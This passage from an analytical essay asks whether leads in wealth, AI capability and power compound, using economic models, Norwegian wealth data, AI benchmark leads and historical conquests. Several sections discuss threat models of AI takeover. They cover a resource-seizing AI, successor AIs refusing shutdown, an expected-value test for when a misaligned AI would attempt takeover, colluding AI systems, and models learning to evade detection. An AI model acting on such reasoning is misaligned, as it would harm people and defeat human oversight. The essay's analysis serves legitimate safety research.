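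This jungle is extremely unequal, but nobody's lead grows in it. Strength is fixed, so having more goods doesn't make a person better at taking more. There is also a limit to what each person can consume. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that without this limit, the strongest person would take everything and leave nothing for the weak. They defend the limit as realistic for people's basic needs, but accept that the desire for wealth has no such limit. The limit also wouldn't apply to an AI system that always had a use for more resources.

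*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) places such a system in the jungle model. It uses Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and assumes the AI can spend resources to become stronger. The AI begins with no strength and no resources, so it has to start with the weakest people, whose resources it can take without spending any of its own. It uses those resources to become strong enough to take from the next weakest, and continues for as long as the next person's resources are worth more than the resources it must spend on the extra strength.

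Suppose that ten people hold \$10 each. The AI can overpower the weakest for nothing, the next for \$3, the next for \$6, and so on. It takes from four people, which leaves it \$22 after costs, and stops because overpowering the fifth would cost \$12 to gain \$10. A moderate fall in these costs can turn a limited theft into a complete takeover. If better technology reduced each step from \$3 to \$1, overpowering the tenth person would cost only \$9, so the AI would take from all ten and keep \$55.

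Gans then gives a reason why the AI might not start gaining power at all. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialised goals. To become stronger, the paperclip maker would have to build an AI that specialises in gaining power. This new AI would be stronger than its maker and have different goals, so it could take the paperclip maker's resources too. People have the same problem with AI, and an AI clever enough to see it would not build the power-seeking specialist. It would still build research assistants, which Gans thinks it could control because they couldn't take anything by force.

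Gans argues that the AI could not rely on ordering its successor to hand over everything it seizes, because the successor could never be certain that its work was finished. The successor would therefore refuse to switch itself off and would go on using resources to gain more power. Gans is less sure about an AI that can improve itself and keep its original goals, and he accepts that the danger returns in that case.

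Gans's main assumption looks fragile, because AI developers already improve models without giving each one a wholly new purpose, and an AI system might expand by running more copies of itself instead of designing a successor. His argument also assumes that the AI has good judgment about its successors, and it does not rule out people building a power-seeking AI themselves. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that a misaligned AI would naturally improve itself without limit, since the AI would have its own alignment problem at every step. Filan's doubt about the chief executive who plants a hidden loyalty is the same argument applied to a person.

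### Coalitions

Gans, like Piccione and Rubinstein, doesn't let the weak combine. When Gans's AI stops after four people, it has \$22 and the other six hold \$60 between them. If those six could combine, strength depended on resources and $m$ were 2, the AI would have only about a 12 per cent chance against them.

Suppose that an actor holds 40 per cent of all resources and that two rivals hold 30 per cent each. With $m$ at 2, the actor's chances are:

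| Conflict | Actor's chance of winning |
| --- | --- |
| Against one rival | 64% |
| Against both in turn, keeping what it wins from the first | 54% |
| All three fighting one another at once | 47% |
| Against both together | 31% |

The largest actor is therefore the favourite only if it can deal with its rivals separately. Each rival has a good reason to join the other. In a three-way fight, a rival has a 26 per cent chance of winning. An alliance of the two has a 69 per cent chance, and each rival's half of that is about 35 per cent. A rival that stands aside while the leader defeats the other then has about a 16 per cent chance against an opponent with 70 per cent of all resources.

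Alliances also waste effort. Their members have to agree that there is a threat, share the burden and trust one another not to make a separate deal. If two allies lose a third of their strength to such problems, their 60 per cent counts as 40 and the actor has an even chance. Sowing confusion and mistrust, which is on Carlsmith's list of mechanisms, could therefore be very valuable to the actor. A side made up of copies of one AI system might have much less trouble coordinating.

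Having many independent rivals doesn't guarantee safety either. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models families or groups that spend resources building power and passing it on to their successors. Power improves their chances in later conflicts, but each further gain takes more resources. Closely matched rivals push one another to keep building power, which can keep them roughly equal. Rivals that are far apart have less reason to build more, because the weaker ones can't catch up and the stronger ones don't need more power to stay ahead.

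In a small society, competition of this kind can keep power in balance. Papazyan finds that beyond a certain population size equality always becomes unstable, and a few groups or a single dictator end up with most of the power unless somebody intervenes. This happens even if those at the top have no cost advantage. AI could concentrate power further by giving them one, or it could change the number of competitors by letting software act as an independent player.

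### Correction after a failed attempt

Societies can also respond by changing the rules. Carlsmith expects that if AI systems began stealing money or seizing infrastructure, people would contain many of the incidents and then act to prevent more. Companies might recall products, legislatures might pass laws and governments might sign treaties. He calls these responses corrective feedback loops. For example, nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States, and countries have largely refrained from human cloning for ethical reasons.

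A larger theft provokes a stronger response, so correction works against compounding. But it is less likely to stop an actor that grows quickly, because people have fewer years to catch it. Suppose that each year people have a 5 per cent chance of discovering what an actor is doing and taking away all it has gained. An actor that needs 30 years to reach half of all wealth has a 21 per cent chance of getting there, while one that needs seven years has a 70 per cent chance. Carlsmith gives rapid progress in AI as a leading reason why correction might fail.

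He describes other ways it could fail. A developer that punishes a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. Precautions may also cost so much that careful companies fall behind careless ones. More capable systems should be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will notice, so the early incidents he calls warning shots could become rarer without the systems becoming safer. The break-in at Hugging Face fits his description of a warning shot. A few years without another such incident could mean that systems had become safer, or only that they had become better at avoiding detection.

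### When an AI would try

All these formulas give the result of a conflict that somebody has already chosen to start. In an essay from his later series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith examines that choice, and says that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. An AI that sees some benefit in power may still have better options. It has to compare its best attempt to seize power with the best thing it could do without one. Let $S$ be the value it places on succeeding, $F$ the value of trying and failing, and $C$ the value of continuing to cooperate. With a chance $p$ of success, it should make the attempt only if

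$$pS + (1-p)F > C, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{C-F}{S-F}$$

If success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and cooperation 60, it should attack only when its chance of success is above 60 per cent. In the coalition example, it would attack a single rival, which it beats 64 per cent of the time, but not an alliance, which it beats only 31 per cent of the time.

People can raise the threshold by changing any of the three values. If they lower the value of failure to minus 100, the AI needs an 80 per cent chance of success. If they instead raise the value of cooperation to 80, the threshold is also 80 per cent. An aversion to lying and stealing would reduce the value of any success that required them, and reducing it from 100 to 80 would raise the threshold to 75 per cent. Carlsmith argues that much of the safety in everyday life similarly comes from a mixture of decent motives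 and poor opportunities. For example, parents teach children that theft is wrong, and shops lock their doors.

This partly answers Thorstad's objection that an agent with several values doesn't sacrifice all but one. But the protection disappears as $p$ approaches 1. An AI that could take over the world easily, and in many different ways, wouldn't need to worry about failure and could probably find a method that its scruples allowed. It would then choose takeover even if it only slightly preferred power to its best alternative. Carlsmith thinks the classic case for AI takeover relies heavily on this extreme situation.

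He thinks people may well be able to avoid giving any single AI such an advantage, but mainly because other powerful AIs would hold it in check. That leaves people vulnerable if the AIs cooperate with one another. In the example with shares of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, if humanity holds one of the 30 per cent shares and two AI systems hold the others, an alliance of the AI systems would win 84 per cent of the time.

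## Whether leads in wealth and power have grown in practice

Norway taxes wealth, so its tax office knows what almost everyone owns, and economists can use the records to check whether richer people's money grows faster. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) studied all Norwegian taxpayers from 2004 to 2015. For each year, it divided what a person's assets earned by what they were worth at the start, adjusting for purchases and sales. Banks and other financial firms supplied much of the data, so people had less room to understate their wealth.

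People at the 90th percentile of net worth (what someone owns minus what they owe) earned annual returns 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th. Much of that gap reflects debt, because people at the 10th percentile owed more than they owned. After taxes, the gap was 10 points. For financial wealth alone, such as deposits and shares, the average return after inflation was −0.44 per cent at the 10th percentile and 1.15 per cent at the 90th. If two people earned those rates and neither added nor withdrew money, the ratio of the richer person's savings to the poorer person's would double in about 44 years.

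Extra risk explains only part of the gap in returns between richer and poorer people. Fagereng and colleagues ranked people by their wealth in 2004 and compared their returns over the next eleven years. The richer people did better even after the study adjusted for how much returns varied. Larger balances tended to earn higher rates even in safe deposit accounts, which is compounding in the strong sense, because having more money raises the rate at which it grows. Other differences in returns come from the investors themselves. A talented investor who gave away half her money would keep her talent, so her success is weaker evidence that wealth itself speeds up growth.

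Near the top, returns rose mainly because of privately owned companies. These earned 10.4 per cent a year on average, but the median was only 0.5 per cent, so a few very successful businesses account for much of the average. Owning a private company also helped some poorer people overtake richer ones. Among people in the poorest tenth by net worth, 21 per cent of business owners reached the richest tenth within eleven years, compared with 7 per cent of those who did not own a business.

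Large fortunes often shrink relative to others over a lifetime. In *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (2015), Arnott, Bernstein and Wu found that only 34 of the 400 people on Forbes magazine's first list of the richest Americans, in 1982, were still on it in 2014. Some of those who dropped off had died and left their money to heirs, and others were still rich but newcomers' fortunes had grown faster. In Norway, children of people who earned high returns on their wealth tended to earn high returns too, but the children of those with the very highest returns fell back towards the average.

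Traces of an old fortune can still last for centuries. *Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2016) compared surnames in Florence's tax records from 1427 and 2011. Having ancestors at the 90th percentile rather than the 10th was associated with a little over 10 per cent more wealth in 2011. The lead shrank over those nearly 600 years rather than compounding.

### If capital no longer needs workers

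AI could remove one of the limits on how fast inherited wealth grows. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, starts from the way capital and labour usually depend on each other. A third hammer is of little use to a carpenter with two hands. As the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and carpenters become more valuable, so wages rise.

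Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which shows how readily capital can replace labour. In a standard model with an amount of capital $K$ and labour $L$,

$$\frac{\text{income from capital}}{\text{income from labour}} \;\text{ is proportional to }\; \left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

The table assumes that capital starts with a third of all income and that the number of workers stays the same.

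| Elasticity | Capital's share after capital doubles | After it grows 1,000-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 20% | Under 0.1% |
| $\sigma = 1$ | 33% | 33% |
| $\sigma = 2$ | 41% | 94% |

When $\sigma$ is below 1, owners of capital as a group receive a smaller share of income as they accumulate more. Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) argued that $\sigma$ had long been above 1, so inequality would tend to grow until a war or an heir's overspending interrupted it. Trammell thinks Piketty was wrong about the past. He cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. But he argues that if robots and AI could do every job, extra robots would stay useful without extra people, and nearly all income would go to whoever owned the robots.

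Small differences in behaviour would then lead to large differences in wealth. Suppose two families have equal fortunes that earn 20 per cent a year, and one saves 90 per cent of its income while the other saves half. After 50 years the first family is more than 33 times as rich as the second, and wages would no longer help the second family catch up. Trammell expects the rich to keep earning higher returns as well, partly because ordinary investors can't easily buy into private companies, which held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now.

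All this depends on full automation. If people kept paying for human nurses or live musicians, labour could remain scarce and expensive, and its share of income might rise. Trammell accepts this for AI that only makes the economy more productive. His forecast also depends on the shocks that used to break up fortunes becoming rarer, and on governments not redistributing much.

Economists often favour a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared out equally, because it doesn't discourage saving. In a note for economists added in January 2026, Trammell argues that if large investors earn higher returns, such a tax would slow the concentration of ownership but not stop it. He wants taxes that take a larger proportion of larger fortunes. Owners could respond by investing elsewhere, and faster growth would make this easier. If two countries start with equal capital and all new investment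 goes to the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade at an interest rate of 5 per cent, but within a year at 100 per cent.

The essay predicts that a group of patient, rich investors would eventually own almost everything. That group could contain thousands of rivals, so its wealth would not necessarily let any one investor control a critical system. The investors might all want low taxes, but one who tried to seize the power grid would threaten the others' property too.

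### Short leads among AI models

An AI company's lead might help it pull further ahead in two ways. A better model attracts customers and investors, whose money buys computing capacity for the next one. The model may also speed up the company's own research. If either effect were strong enough, the lead should tend to grow.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 tests into one index of AI ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen other models took the top place between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

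Companies' leads lasted longer than those of individual models, because OpenAI often replaced its own leading model with another. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI held the top place from December 2025 until at least June 2026. Its margin over the best rival rose from about 1.3 points in December to 5 points in late April, then fell to 0.3 points after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. The uncertainty in each score is larger than any of these margins, so the order of the companies is sometimes in doubt.

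The best freely downloadable models have stayed close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that they trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The method somewhat favors open models, and a stricter comparison puts the recent gap at six months. The gap may be wider than that, since open models seem to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best work. The one-month increase is very weak evidence that the lead is compounding.

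Cheap open models also limit the value of a lead in AI. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models. A company must therefore keep improving its models just to have something that others can't get for almost nothing.

The American lead over China in AI has lasted much longer than any one company's lead. Epoch AI reports that every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. No single American company holds that lead, but the US government would if it took control of them all.

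### What a lead that feeds itself would look like

Computing capacity is the resource that money buys most directly, so it can be used to test the first loop. Epoch AI's estimates of the computation used in training don't closely match its scores.

| Model | Released | Training operations (estimate) | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 147.1 |
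| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ | 149.7 |

GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the training compute. Nine months after Grok 4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek beat it with about a fiftieth. Epoch AI calls the compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and later models benefit from methods that developers had to discover while building earlier ones. Computing capacity still matters for experiments and for serving customers. But heavy spending on Grok 4 did not give its developer a lasting lead.

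Investors also help challengers. xAI was founded in 2023, when OpenAI already had GPT-4, and two years later its Grok 4 matched the score of OpenAI's o3. Suppliers with their own models sometimes help rivals too. Google competes with Anthropic but has invested in it and rents it computers. As long as rich backers will fund the companies in second and third place, the leader can't rely on its extra revenue to shut them out.

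The research loop could be faster. Suppose that AI can help with a fraction $f$ of the time a research project takes and does that part $k$ times as quickly. The whole project then speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

If writing code takes 40 per cent of research time and AI does it five times as fast, research goes about 1.47 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the figure would be only 1.67, because people would still have to choose questions and wait for experiments. A company whose models write nearly all its code may therefore have sped up its research much less than that share of code suggests. If AI could speed up 90 per cent of the work fivefold, research would go almost 3.6 times as fast.

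Rivals use AI too, so the leader's advantage depends on how much more its own AI speeds up research. If the leader's models make research 1.47 times as fast and a rival's slightly older models make it 1.3 times as fast, the leader does 13 per cent more research than the rival, or about a month and a half of extra progress a year. The rival could easily gain that much from published ideas and the leader's departing employees. The lead would reinforce itself if a larger lead increased the leader's relative speed by more than leaked ideas helped the rival catch up.

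A direct measurement would have to compare research with and without AI help, which is difficult once researchers use AI for everything. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, though they believed the tools had saved them time. Those tools are long out of date, so the trial is weak evidence about the speed of research in late 2026, but it is a good reason to distrust a company's impression of how much faster it has become.

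A short lead can still be dangerous if its holder can use it to gain a lasting advantage. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April. Project Glasswing's partners had been using the model to look for such flaws. A company with worse intentions could have kept the flaws secret and used them to plant backdoors, which might have outlasted its lead in AI by years.

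### The East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, went through all five links of the argument in the eighteenth century. In June 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 of its soldiers against about 50,000 under Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal. The Company had already made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, and Bengal's leading bankers supported the plot. Mir Jafar kept his troops out of the fighting at the Battle of Plassey, the nawab's army broke up, and the Company put Mir Jafar on the throne.

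The East India Company put its most important ally, Mir Jafar, in power and received around £2.5 million in return. Clive personally received another £234,000. Three years later the Company replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who handed over the revenue of three districts to support its troops.

Mir Qasim soon turned against the Company and allied with the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam, and the ruler of neighbouring Awadh. By October 1764, the Company had been drawing money from Bengal for seven years. That month, about 7,000 of its soldiers defeated the alliance's army of roughly 40,000 at Buxar. The following year the emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Clive expected this to leave about £1.65 million a year after expenses.

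The Company used taxes to pay soldiers, who in turn protected tax collection. Its armies across India grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to about 115,000 in 1782, an average of 10 per cent a year. This is the clearest case here of a private organisation using force to compound its power, and the Company started with an army one-seventeenth the size of its opponent's.

The East India Company's finances were much less impressive. Military costs used up the revenue, officials enriched themselves, and a famine in 1769 and 1770 killed a large part of Bengal's population. In 1772 a credit crisis in Europe left the Company unable to meet its debts, and it asked the British government for help. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million, limited its dividends and passed the Regulating Act, which gave the government a role in how the Company ruled Bengal. A 1784 law put the Company's political decisions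 under ministers' supervision, and the Crown took over completely in 1858, after a large rebellion in India.

The Company had friends in Parliament, including Clive. But its directors and shareholders lived in Britain, where its soldiers were of no use to it, so it had to accept the terms of a loan in London even though it had defeated an emperor in India.

### The conquistadors as precedents

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, uses three conquests to argue that an AI might not need more power than the rest of the world combined to take it over. Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec Empire, Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca Empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Each began with a tiny fraction of the resources his opponents had. Kokotajlo argues that the conquerors' technological advantage was far from overwhelming, and that they had also learned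 from earlier conquests how to deceive rulers and recruit allies. An AI with a similarly modest advantage in technology and cunning might therefore succeed.

The Spaniards were greatly outnumbered. Cortés set out in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, part of a history textbook. When Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in an ambush, an Inca army of some 40,000 was nearby. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* says that historians attribute the conquests to a combination of causes, including Spanish boldness, guns and horses, and divisions within both empires that gave the Spaniards local allies.

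Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs fought beside Cortés in the siege of Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital. His 600 men look more like one member of a large coalition than a small force that beat an empire, though the Spanish later took control of their allies. The precedent is still worrying, because a misaligned AI might not need to defeat everyone if it could help one group of people defeat another and become indispensable to the winners. Kokotajlo himself raises this possibility.

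Disease is the other main objection. Smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlán, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives it as much weight in Cortés's victory as military resources and strategy. Kokotajlo replies that disease didn't help Afonso. He also estimates that it can't have reduced the American empires' strength by more than about 90 per cent, which would still have left them far stronger than the invaders. One critic answered that a society that loses most of its people may no longer be able to organise a defence, so its strength could fall much further than its population.

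Afonso is a weak replacement for the American cases, because holding trading ports is much easier than governing an empire. The examples are also skewed toward success, because Kokotajlo looked for a third after choosing two famous successes, and less famous expeditions went badly. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez took about 300 men inland from the Florida coast, and four of them survived. The conquests show that a small group can win, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how often one would.

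Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés* says that Cortés was probably the richest man in the New World after the conquest, and that his wealth and popularity led the Spanish crown to curtail his power.

### Fortunes that states overrode

Modern governments have also overridden very rich people, sometimes unjustly. In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia and controlled the oil company Yukos. He funded opposition parties and, at a televised meeting, confronted President Vladimir Putin about corruption. That October, armed officers arrested him on his plane. A court convicted him of fraud and tax evasion in a case widely seen as political, and he spent ten years in custody. The government demanded billions of dollars in back taxes from Yukos and auctioned its main oil-producing business, which the state-owned company Rosneft soon acquired.

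Jack Ma's position was closer to the third link of the argument, because he controlled a critical system. He had founded Ant Group, which ran Alipay, a payment service with about a billion users in China. On 24 October 2020 he criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later, the authorities stopped Ant's stock market flotation, which would have been the largest in history. Ma largely disappeared from public view for months, and in 2023 he gave up control of the company.

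Ma could in principle have threatened to switch off Alipay, but his engineers and servers were in China, where the police could have reached them within hours. Khodorkovsky's money didn't help him either when officers arrested him on his plane. Both cases come from authoritarian states. A democratic government would normally need a law or a court order before acting against an owner, which might give the owner time to move assets or persuade allies.

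Unlike these men, the East India Company and Cortés had soldiers in places where their opponents were weak. But both lost power to states that their soldiers couldn't threaten. This suggests that wealth grows into power most easily where nobody stronger can reach its owner, though a few famous cases can't establish a rule.

Timing also mattered. The Aztecs' enemies never joined them against Cortés, and the alliance against the East India Company formed only after the Company had taken much of Bengal's money. Parliament took 16 years after Plassey to pass the Regulating Act, whereas China stopped Ma in ten days. The Chinese government already had the legal power, the information and the police, so it didn't need a coalition.

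Today's AI companies have no such advantage in force over the governments of the countries where they operate. None has an army, and their data centres are large and easy to locate. But the Russian and Chinese governments didn't need Yukos or Ant to command their police. A government whose police and army ran on one company's AI might need that company's cooperation to arrest its leaders.
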